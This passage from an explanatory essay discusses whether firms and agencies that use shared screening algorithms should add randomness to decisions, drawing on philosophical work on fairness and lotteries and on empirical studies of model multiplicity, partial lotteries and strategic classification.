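This overlap limits how much a second model can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how accurate the results would be if a decision model decided the cases in which it had high confidence and passed the rest to one of the inexpensive language models. At best, the combination was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Combining the verdicts of several models was never clearly more accurate than using the best of them alone.

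The study can't show why such different models make the same mistakes. JEV's developer doesn't disclose its training data. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI language model to label some examples, so the Decider may have learned some of that model's mistakes. None of the material was about job applicants, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller in hiring. But a firm that buys a second model to check its first should test whether the second is right where the first is wrong, because a different vendor and design don't guarantee this.

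## When does chance treat a person fairly?

Suppose one of the ten firms rejects the applicant because its software marks down graduates of her college. The software learned this from a few alumni who happened to be poor employees, and the pattern doesn't hold for other graduates. The rejection is a mistake and may deprive her of a job. That doesn't mean the firm has wronged her, or that it would have treated her better by drawing lots.

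In 2022 Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that a single rejection of this kind usually doesn't wrong the applicant, but that the same rejection at every firm may well do so. They were writing about employers and lenders, who are largely free to choose their own criteria.

### Why one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman first ask what an applicant might mean by calling a decision arbitrary. She might mean that she couldn't have predicted it. This is a reasonable complaint if the firm advertised one set of qualifications and then used another, but the firm's fault is then misleading her. Or she might mean that no rule constrained the decision. An algorithm always follows rules, however, even if she can't understand them. She may still have good reasons to want an explanation, which could expose racial discrimination, reveal an error in her data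 or tell her what to improve, but these reasons don't give her a right to a sensible rule.

The rejected applicant's most plausible complaint is that the rule was unreasonable because it didn't serve even the firm's own aim of finding good employees. One mistake can't prove this, since every screening rule produces some. She would have to show that the firm had evidence that another rule would do better overall. Even then, her complaint would assume that the firm owes it to *her* to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

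Rejecting people for some reasons, such as race, wrongs them. An employer would wrong the people it rejected for their race even if race were statistically useful in predicting performance, so the wrong can't be that the rule is arbitrary.

The applicant might reply that a firm should at least treat like cases alike. If this means that the firm should apply its rule consistently, a deterministic program already does so. If it means that the rule should give the same result to people who are alike, the applicant has to say in what respect they must be alike. Creel and Hellman cite the legal scholar Peter Westen, who pointed out in 1982 that people are alike only relative to a purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. If the factory's software picks the woman and passes over the man, it is worse at finding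 widget makers than it could be, but this is the same complaint about inefficiency that Creel and Hellman have already rejected.

This works for a factory, which can choose its own purpose. A court or a benefits office can't, because the law sets the purpose and may give people a right to the result. Creel and Hellman allow for this when they say an isolated arbitrary decision does matter if some other right is at stake.

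### What changes when every firm makes the same mistake

If all ten firms use software that marks her down because of her college, the applicant may lose access to a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman say that this is objectionable under many moral theories, whether because it limits her freedom, leaves her among the worst off or lowers her standing in society. Exclusion on this scale therefore needs a justification. Firms can at least say that their rule finds them good workers if it is accurate, but not if it relies on an accident in the training data.

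Arbitrariness matters only because it removes the justification for excluding someone. Even an accurate rule may be unjustified if the exclusion is severe enough, since a benefit to firms isn't always a good enough reason to shut a person out. How strong the justification must be depends on how many firms use the rule and how important the opportunity is.

Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity instead of searching for arbitrary features. They point out that if anyone could list the people the software misjudges, it would not have misjudged them. They propose that firms choose at random among several good models, and that the state stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector.

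The argument does not establish who has wronged the applicant. Each firm turned her down for one job, which wrongs nobody according to the first half of the argument, and no firm decided to keep her out of the profession. The vendor or the state seems better placed to answer for the overall pattern, because a single employer may not know what software its rivals use. The argument also applies when no software is shared. If ten unrelated recruiters all misread an unusual career, the applicant is just as excluded, and her exclusion needs just as much justification.

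### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome gives a reason to favour chance even in a single decision. He holds that fairness concerns claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good they are owed, perhaps because of need, merit or a promise. This reason is distinct from the overall benefit of giving them the good.

In *Fairness*, Hooker (2005) discusses Broome's example of a commander who must send one soldier on a mission that will probably be fatal. One soldier has special talents that make success more likely, which is a reason to send her, but her claim to stay behind is as strong as anyone else's. Fairness therefore favours drawing lots, although the mission may be important enough to outweigh fairness.

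Broome's principle is that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Someone who owes Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600 can follow it by paying Jack £200 and Jill £400. A job or a kidney can't be divided this way. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that when two people have equal claims to such a good, the perfectly fair course on Broome's theory is to give it to neither. That would usually be a waste, so the next best option is a lottery, which gives both people an equal chance even though only one of them can receive the good.

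When one person's claim is slightly stronger than another's, Broome favours a weighted lottery that gives that person the higher chance. He finds it implausible that someone who would have a 50% chance if the claims were equal should have no chance if their claim is slightly weaker.

Hooker thinks weighted lotteries are unfair, and accepts lotteries only when claims are equal. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger. Hooker asks why anyone should run a lottery that gives the second person a one-in-a-thousand chance of the medicine. And if one person deserves a prize four times as much as another, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to the more deserving person.

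Piller replies that deciding fairly means weighing two kinds of unfairness against each other. If the claims stand at 51 to 49, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant denies the other a 49% chance, while a lottery risks only a slightly unfair result. If they stand at 90 to 10, a direct award denies the other only a 10% chance, while a lottery risks rewarding someone whose claim is one-ninth as strong. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar, and argues that Broome's theory allows this, though it sets no threshold for similarity.

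### When nobody knows whose claim is stronger

The discussion so far has assumed that the strength of each person's claim is known. Software can only estimate it, and Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that this strengthens the case for using chance. In one US census dataset, 95% of people had the same recorded features as some people with high incomes and some with low incomes, so no model using those features could tell with certainty which group they belonged to. In Swiss records of unemployed people who received no help, 44% were still out of work after a year. Among the quarter whom the models ranked most at risk, only 63% were, so a programme that chose this quarter for help because of their risk would be wrong about more than a third of them.

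Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to draw lots. If there is a 60% chance that Ann has a stronger claim than Beth, always choosing Ann picks the right person 60% of the time. A lottery weighted 60 to 40 in Ann's favor does so only 52% of the time.

The argument is stronger when decisions repeat. Suppose ten firms each have one interview slot and rely on the same estimate, but Beth is the stronger candidate. If they all choose Ann, Beth gets no interviews. If each runs its own lottery with a 60% chance for Ann and 40% for Beth, the chance that Beth gets none is about 0.6%. Jain and colleagues also worry about decisions that build on each other. A person who gets one job gains experience that strengthens her claim to the next, and good medical care may lengthen a patient's life expectancy, which helps her get more care.

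They accept part of Hooker's objection and would leave very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. They also don't think inconsistent human deciders provide the right kind of chance. A recruiter's moods don't give people chances in proportion to their claims, and social prejudice concentrates bad outcomes on some groups.

### Can certainty be closer to fair than chance?

Hedden and Raghavan question whether any of this counts against a shared hiring rule. One possible reply is that only outcomes matter. Eyal takes that view in *Against Fair Chances*, arguing that fairness doesn't apply directly to how risks and prospects are distributed. Hedden and Raghavan prefer not to rely on such a controversial claim.

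Hedden and Raghavan point out that job candidates seldom have equal claims, because some are better qualified. Fairness may then require firms to hire the candidates with the strongest claims. Broome says it doesn't, but Hedden and Raghavan object that he offers no argument for this beyond finding it plausible.

Even if Broome is right, a fixed rule can come closer to the fair chances than a random choice does. Suppose fairness requires a 90% chance for the stronger candidate and 10% for the weaker one. A rule that always picks the stronger candidate gives them 100% and 0%, so each chance is off by 10 percentage points. A coin toss gives them 50% each, which is off by 40 points.

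The 90–10 example shows that adding chance doesn't automatically make a system fairer, but this result depends on a large gap between the candidates' claims. If the fair chances were 60% and 40%, the fixed rule would be 40 points off and the coin toss only 10. The result also assumes that the rule picks the stronger candidate. If it always picked the weaker one, it would be 90 points off in the 90–10 case. If we don't know which candidate the rule will favour, it beats the coin toss in that case on average only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of favouring the stronger one. A rule that is good overall may fall below that threshold for applicants with unusual careers.

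### Could the excluded reasonably object?

Creel has since defended her view with contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that rules are wrong if someone could reasonably reject them. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues that people whom every firm's software screens out could reasonably reject a shared system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion without merely moving it to other people.

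Contractualists compare the complaints of individuals, which supports Creel's argument when one person can receive the same good more than once. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally good candidates and ten firms each have one interview slot. If the firms share a ranking that puts Ann first, she gets all ten interviews. If each firm tosses its own coin instead, Ann and Beth get about five each. Ann can complain that the coin tosses lose her about five interviews, but Beth has a more serious complaint against the ranking, which leaves her with none.

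The answer fails if there is only one job. A coin toss would then give Beth a chance only by reducing Ann's, and whoever lost would have the same complaint. This is the situation in Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of jobs, and it doesn't meet Creel's own condition, because randomising only changes who is excluded.

Creel's argument is also weaker if, as Hedden and Raghavan think, an interview is worth little without the job. They reject her claim that people who are screened out never had a chance. A sports team that misses the playoffs, they argue, still had a chance of winning the title when the season began. The comparison fits an applicant who could have written a better CV, but it fits less well when a rule rejects an applicant because of the college she attended. That rule was always going to reject her, so she had a chance only in the sense that nobody yet knew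 the result.

### When chance has already chosen the model

Other researchers worry that chance already decides too much, because it helps determine which model a firm uses. Developers who train a model twice on the same data with different random seeds can get two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This is called model multiplicity.

Creel and Hellman give the example of 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model accepts every qualified applicant except Juan, and another accepts every qualified applicant except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so the developer has no reason to prefer either for its accuracy, but the choice determines whether Juan or Alice is rejected.

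Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why someone should be bound by the model that refused her a loan when an equally accurate one would have approved it. Accuracy can't justify the lender's choice between the two. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which someone makes without thinking about it or even noticing it, from a random one, which someone deliberately leaves to chance and can explain. A developer who uses whichever model training happens to produce has chosen arbitrarily, so on this view a lottery can be less arbitrary than a fixed rule.

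Black and colleagues contrast Creel and Hellman with the many legal scholars who want protection from arbitrary algorithms even when only one firm uses them. But they also cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative. Alice can't insist on the model that accepts her, because Juan could insist on the other. She can reasonably ask that the developer have a reason for the choice. For example, a developer could pick whichever of the equally accurate models treats demographic groups most equally.

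More accurate models won't necessarily solve the problem. Black and colleagues argue that they can differ more in their predictions, because a complex model has more ways to change when its training changes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models differed less when greater capacity made them more accurate.

To find out how many people are in Alice's position, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on different random resamples of the same data. For each person, they calculated the chance that two of these models would agree. If $B$ models judge someone, and $B_0$ of them say no and $B_1$ say yes, this chance is

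$$\text{self-consistency} = 1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 100 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and about 0.5 if they split evenly. It does not measure accuracy.

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency on COMPAS, a widely used US dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. With one common type of model, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of people it was close to 0.5, so their result was effectively a coin toss. A court that used just one of these models would never see this, because the model would give each person the same answer every time, even though many of those answers depended on which data happened to be in the training sample.

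This instability can affect some groups more than others. In Old Adult, a dataset drawn from an old US census, predictions were less stable for men than for women. In COMPAS, they were about equally stable across racial groups, and Cooper and colleagues rarely found large differences elsewhere. Where such a difference exists, members of one group depend more on luck than members of another, and comparing error rates alone could miss this. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues show that adjusting models to make results fairer between groups can make the models disagree more about individuals, and that good figures for the groups can hide this disagreement.

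Creel and Hellman would respond to such disagreement by picking one of the models at random for each decision. Cooper and colleagues would instead take a vote and have the system give no answer when the models disagree too much. With a threshold of 0.75, the system's error rate in Old Adult was 8% for the people it judged and would have been close to 40% for those it left undecided. But in COMPAS it would have left almost half the people undecided. Someone still has to decide those cases, and an official who sees the same information may decide them just as arbitrarily.

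*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, suggests that how serious the problem is depends on whether people have equivalent opportunities elsewhere. It accepts that some arbitrariness in hiring may be tolerable, or even necessary to stop all firms from making the same choices. Alice can apply to another firm, but a patient whose diagnosis depends on the choice of model may have no other hospital to go to.

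### Five decisions

Suppose a firm's two finalists for a job score 81 and 80, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. If the firm knows nothing else about them, there is only about a 56% chance that the higher scorer is better. Only one can get the job, but the firm can give them similar chances, as Broome's theory favours. Hooker would give the job to the better candidate, but the firm can barely tell who that is. On Creel and Hellman's view, the firm wrongs neither candidate if it takes the higher scorer. The case for a lottery is stronger if many firms use the same scores, because the same doubtful one-point difference would then decide every contest between the two. If the scores were 90 and 70, the higher scorer would almost certainly be better, and a lottery could be unfair to her.

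Jain and colleagues imagine two patients who need the same kidney. One would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Suppose neither would survive without it. Over 100 such cases, always choosing the first patient would save 51 people on average. A lottery weighted by the patients' chances of survival would save about 50, but it would give the second patient a 49% chance of getting the kidney.

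If the chances of survival are instead 99% and 1%, a weighted lottery again loses about one life per 100 transplants, because it seldom picks the second patient. But it gives that patient only a 1% chance of a kidney that would almost certainly not save them, so the same loss of life achieves much less fairness. This supports Piller's view that lotteries suit similar claims, and it explains why Hooker's objection is convincing when claims differ greatly in strength.

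Chances of survival may also be the wrong measure of a claim. Piller notes that if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim is stronger than an old one's, but if they have a claim to treatment when they are ill, age makes no difference. Doctors and the public have to decide which claim patients have before anyone can set the odds of getting treatment, and more accurate predictions of survival won't settle that question.

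An agency that has the money to pay everyone legally entitled to a benefit has no reason to draw lots. Hooker imagines someone who owes Jack and Jill £50 each and burns the money instead of paying. He has treated them equally, but neither has received what he owed them. Hooker and Broome both think he should have paid. Hooker calls what he did unfair, while Broome calls it fair but wrong, because claims should be satisfied as well as treated equally.

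The same goes for false accusations. Robodebt would have been no more just if it had sent its unfounded demands to randomly chosen people. The agency owes it to each person who received a wrong demand to withdraw it, whatever happens to the others. Lotteries are relevant only when a benefit is scarce. Black and colleagues give the example of public housing for equally needy applicants. In Jain and colleagues' Swiss data, the most effective programmes for unemployed people had room for fewer than 5% of them, so some people with good claims were bound to miss out.

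Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, and each has a right to a judgment on the evidence against them. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 60% probability of being guilty. A lottery that gave each a 60% chance of conviction would convict 60 people on average, 24 of them innocent. A court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt would acquit all 100. If ten models or ten judges would split evenly on whether someone is guilty, their disagreement is evidence of doubt, which is a reason to favour the defendant. Cooper and colleagues' idea of declining to decide is therefore closer to the right response than a lottery.

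Borrowers compete for a lender's money to some extent, but a borrower who can't repay her loan can end up worse off than if she had been refused. Chance is therefore less clearly a favour to a loan applicant than to a job applicant. A lender also needs to know why its models disagree. Suppose it requires a 92% chance of repayment. For one applicant, 100 equally accurate models give estimates between 91% and 93%, half of them above the cutoff. For another, who has little credit history, the estimates range from 75% to 99%, again with half above. Both applicants have a self-consistency of about 0.5, so the lender can't distinguish the two cases by that score alone.

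The models make nearly the same prediction for the first applicant, who is just close to the cutoff. Drawing lots between her and similar applicants would cost the lender little, and if other lenders use the same cutoff, it could save her from being refused everywhere over a difference of one percentage point. The second applicant might be an excellent customer or might have a one-in-four chance of default. A draw could leave her with a debt she can't pay, so both she and the lender would be better off if the lender first asked for her rent or bank records.

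## How can decisions be varied, and what does that cost?

A firm that wants to leave some decisions to chance must choose who enters the draw, what odds they get and how often it draws. Suppose it has 200 applicants, 50 interview slots and a model that estimates each applicant's chance of being suitable. Normally it would interview the 50 with the highest estimates. It could add chance in at least four ways, which differ in whom they help and how many suitable candidates the firm misses.

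### Four kinds of draw

The firm could choose a model at random, as Creel and Hellman suggest. For example, it could train ten models that each pick 50 applicants, then draw one and interview everyone on its list. An applicant on four of the ten lists would have a 40% chance of an interview. If the models are equally accurate, the firm loses no accuracy on average.

A weighted lottery selects people at random instead of models. In Jain and colleagues' version, from their paper on scarce resources, the firm fills one place at a time, and a person's chance in each round is her claim divided by the total claims of everyone still waiting. Suppose three people with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for two places. Their chances in the first round are 45%, 30% and 25%. Their chances of getting a place in either round are 79%, 65% and 56%.

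A full lottery can make a firm less likely to pick someone suitable, because weak candidates collectively hold many of the tickets. Suppose 50 applicants each have an 80% chance of being suitable and the other 150 each have a 40% chance. A firm that fills a slot from the top of its list has an 80% chance of picking someone suitable, compared with 56% if it uses a lottery weighted by those chances.

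A partial lottery limits the draw to people near the cutoff. The firm might interview the top 25 applicants outright, reject the bottom 125 and draw lots among the 50 in between for the other 25 slots. Suppose ten firms do this independently, using the same estimates and giving everyone in the draw an equal chance. Almost all of the middle 50 will get at least one interview, so about 125 people will get none, compared with 150 under a fixed cutoff. The bottom 125 are still rejected everywhere, so a partial lottery helps an applicant whose estimate is too low only if that estimate is near the cutoff.

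The firm could also base the draw on disagreement between models. It trains several models on different samples of its data, interviews every applicant they all pick, and rejects every applicant none of them picks. The rest enter a draw for the remaining slots, weighted by the share of models that picked them. Unlike a draw among applicants near the cutoff, this draw doesn't include a borderline applicant if the models agree about her.

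### What the draws cost

Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries in a simulation in which each decider accepted a quarter of the applicants, using slightly different estimates of the same claims. They measured the loss in expected utility, the expected share of chosen people who turn out suitable. When claims followed a bell curve and there were more than two deciders, a lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% cut systemic rejection by over 20%. Wider draws lowered expected utility disproportionately more.

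In this simulation, one person could win places from several deciders, as an applicant can get several interviews. The lotteries reduced systemic rejection by spreading those places among more people. They couldn't do this if the number of jobs were fixed and each person could hold only one.

They also used the Swiss unemployment records described earlier, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They tried three types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a person, a decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, and a random forest averages many trees. For the disagreement lottery, they trained 11 versions of each type, each on half of the training data. They then ran a lottery near the cutoff with the same numbers of places and people as the disagreement lottery. The last three columns show the share of chosen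 people who stayed out of work for at least a year.

| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Fixed choice | Disagreement lottery | Lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, the programme could draw lots for nearly a third of its places and lose only one well-chosen person in 500 (0.2 percentage points). The decision tree was much less stable, so far more people entered the draw and the loss was larger. The disagreement lottery probably lost fewer well-chosen people than the lottery near the cutoff because its odds were more informative. People near the cutoff have similar scores and so get similar odds, whereas the share of models that pick someone can range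 from one in 11 to ten in 11.

Another version drew lots among people who resembled few others in the data. With the random forest, 20% of people entered this draw for only 1% of places, so each entrant had about a 1% chance. The programme still lost 0.4 points, twice as much as with the disagreement lottery.

### Draws compared with averages

A firm with 11 models could also combine them into one, which often improves accuracy, as it did in the simulated ensembles earlier. But a combined model always gives the same applicant the same answer. If five of the 11 models accept an applicant, a majority vote rejects her at every firm that uses it. If ten firms instead each draw one of the 11 models independently at random, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.2%.

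Picking a model at random can't help someone whom every model rejects. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a set of equally good models may produce only a small part of the equally good choices. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two models can produce at most two of them.

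In a healthcare case study, the sampled models still excluded the same people, and combining the models didn't represent the range of equally good choices either. One reason is that biased or incomplete data can lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky. A weighted lottery would give these people at least a small chance, as long as their estimated claims were above zero.

### Can retraining make models err on different people?

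Choosing a model at random protects people best when the models make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, firms can produce such models by retraining on the same data with new random seeds. An earlier section gave their bound on the chance that every model misjudges the same person.

The proof uses a table for one applicant, with a row for each seed and a column for each possible training sample. Each cell shows whether that seed and sample give the right answer about her. Let $q$ be the share of wrong cells, which must be below one half, and let $\rho$ be the chance that two samples give different answers with the same seed.

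Each seed has a usual answer, the one it gives on most samples. If that answer is wrong, at least half the cells in that seed's row are wrong, so at most a fraction $2q$ of seeds can have a wrong usual answer. On at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of samples, at most a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of seeds give a different answer from their usual one. On such a sample, a new seed is wrong with probability at most $2q+\sqrt{\rho}$, and raising this bound to the power $k$ gives the bound for $k$ seeds.

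The condition on $q$ holds for most people if the models are accurate. If training has at least a 99% chance of producing a model with an error rate of 5% or less, then $q$ is below one half for at least 88% of people. This guarantee doesn't cover the remaining people (up to 12%), who may include those who most need protection.

They also prove a lower limit on how much extra data is needed, in the worst case, when a shared sample may miss a small group. New seeds can't fix that omission. In the earlier example, where one sample had a 37% chance of missing the group, reducing that chance to 0.1% takes about seven times as much data. Each further tenfold reduction takes additional data equal to 2.3 times the original sample.

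Training procedures stable enough for the guarantee also need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate samples are more efficient when the number of models is far below $1/\rho^2$, which is 10,000 if $\rho$ is 1%. Ten firms would therefore do better to train on separate data if they can. But ten full-sized samples require ten times as much data as one, and if the firms split a single sample instead, each model will probably be less accurate.

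### One draw per firm and per case

Draws at different firms have to be independent. An applicant gets only one chance if a vendor makes a single draw for all ten firms, or if the firms run identical software with the same seed.

Within a firm, each case should get only one draw. Suppose a screening system wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified applicants. If someone can send the same CV 20 times and get a fresh draw each time, her chance of getting through at least once is

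$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Suppose half of all applicants are qualified. Qualified applicants have an 80% chance of being accepted each time they apply, and unqualified applicants have a 5% chance. If everyone applies once, 94% of those accepted are qualified. If everyone applies 20 times, only 61% are. A firm can prevent this by storing the first random decision and reusing it whenever the same person applies for the same job.

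An unqualified person who applies once to each of 20 firms also has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. Storing the draws keeps each firm's own risk at 5% but doesn't change that overall chance.

Like separate evaluations, independent draws favour people who can apply often, and these people tend to be wealthier. If each application has a 10% chance, someone who sends five has a 41% chance of at least one success, while an equally good applicant who sends 25 has a 93% chance. Hedden and Raghavan note, however, that unemployed people may have more time to apply. Limiting applications would narrow the gap but give misjudged applicants fewer chances.

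An appeal is pointless if the firm just runs a fixed rule on the same file again, because the applicant will get the same answer. If the system is random, running it again gives her another chance, whether or not the first decision was wrong. That helps little if the system usually misjudges her. Someone with a 90% chance of wrongful rejection on each run has an 81% chance of being rejected twice. A useful appeal brings in something new, such as corrected data or a reviewer who uses a different method.

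### Gaming a known rule

Applicants who know a rule may change their files to satisfy it without becoming better at the job. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats such gaming as a contest in which the decision-maker chooses a rule and applicants then decide whether changing their features is worthwhile. It notes that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping rules secret, especially in credit scoring.

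Choosing a rule at random can deter gaming even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose an interview is worth $1,000 to an unsuitable applicant, and changing her file to satisfy one rule costs $600. If the firm always uses that rule, she will pay. If the firm instead tosses a coin to choose between two such rules, she can pay $600 for a 50% chance, worth $500, or $1,200 for a certain interview, worth $1,000, so neither is worthwhile. But if each rule cost only $200 to satisfy, she would satisfy both.

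Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best mixture of rules is at least as accurate as the best single rule, since a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. On three datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees did better than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Using more than two trees added little. A mixture can also deter qualified people from correcting a misleading impression, so it improves accuracy only if it deters enough unqualified people from gaming to make up for this.

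Research has found that hiding a fixed rule can work better than publishing a mixture of rules and drawing one at random, as long as applicants act alone. But applicants who pool even a few results can work out the hidden rule, whereas past results from a published mixture don't show which rule will be drawn next.

Their system draws a new rule for every prediction, so an unqualified applicant who can reapply gets more chances to be accepted. If the firm instead keeps using the first rule it drew for her, she may be able to work out what that rule is and change her file to suit it. The firm may have to limit how often people can resubmit.

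The firm also has to keep its promise to draw at random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that a firm that gains accuracy from a random rule has an incentive to abandon it. Once the prospect of a draw has discouraged applicants from gaming, the firm can do better by applying a single rule to the files they submit. If applicants expect the firm to switch, they will game that single rule, so the firm may need an outside auditor to confirm that it draws at random.

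### What research grants show about small score changes

New Zealand's Health Research Council began using lotteries to award some research grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes how such lotteries work. Many funders reject proposals below a quality threshold and give the rest equal odds, so a clearly better proposal can lose to a weaker one. The Swiss foundation estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

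A funder that knows the probability of every outcome can't increase its expected benefit by drawing lots. A lottery's expected benefit is an average of the expected benefits of the options it might select, so the best single option is at least as good. A lottery can still protect a funder that doesn't know the probabilities and wants to limit the worst case. For example, two proposals might compete for one grant when nobody can say how likely either is to be the better one. Choosing one outright could leave the better proposal with no chance of funding, but a coin toss guarantees it a 50% chance.

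Lotteries should also make small score differences matter less, but *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) shows that existing designs can still produce large jumps in a proposal's chance of winning. In the paper's example, eight proposals compete for two awards. The top proposal gets one, and the next two have equal chances of the other. If one reviewer gives the fourth proposal one more point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from 0% to 33%, while the chances of the other two in the draw fall from 50% to 33%.

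The researchers also simulated lotteries using review scores from two machine-learning conferences. In the worst case, changing a single review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. Under an ordinary cutoff, one point can change that chance from 0% to 100%, but some applicants in these lotteries still depend heavily on a single reviewer's score.

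Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes chances rise steadily with scores:

$$\text{chance}=w\times\text{score}+b$$

The rule raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The funder chooses the slope $w$, then sets $b$ so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With two awards, $w=2$ and $b=-0.6$, proposals that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100% of winning one. If the score of 0.4 rises to 0.42, that proposal's chance rises only to about 23%.

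A flatter slope makes applicants' chances more stable but gives more awards to lower-scoring proposals. Suppose 100 applicants compete for ten awards, and four reviewers score each applicant from 1 to 10. The funder can choose a slope at which a one-point change in one review never changes anyone's chance by more than about six percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the winners' expected average score is then at most about one point below the average of the ten highest-scoring applicants, and that no other rule with the same limit on changes can have a much smaller worst-case loss.

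### When people make the final decision

If a person makes the final decision, varying the model may have little effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two years. The models were similarly accurate but placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

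When the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The experiment therefore can't rule out an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chance, from roughly 4% to 5%.

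The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the scores as cutoffs. Arbitrary differences between models could matter much more where software rejects people before anyone reads their applications. The result suggests that choosing a model at random would have varied this university's decisions little.

### More than one way to qualify

Firms can also vary decisions by giving people different ways to qualify. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* for a system in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's opportunities. They build on Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decision points that control access to later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, or if it shuts people out more strictly. It can be too severe even if there is a good reason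 for it.

The researchers discuss a society in which a test at age 16 decides who becomes a warrior, and only warriors live well. Even if the test is fair and accurate, someone with a talent for crafts has no route to a good life. A lottery among those near the pass mark might make that person a warrior, but they still couldn't succeed through crafts. The researchers therefore want people to have several kinds of opportunity and several ways to show their ability.

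An employer could let applicants qualify through either their CV or a sample of their work. If the program that scores CVs always gives people with unusual careers a very low score, a lottery among applicants near the cutoff won't help them, but a work sample might. The employer would have to pay for a second assessment, and more unqualified people would get through. If each assessment wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified applicants and the errors are independent, nearly 10% will pass at least one. The employer could raise both pass marks to compensate, but some qualified people would then fail both.
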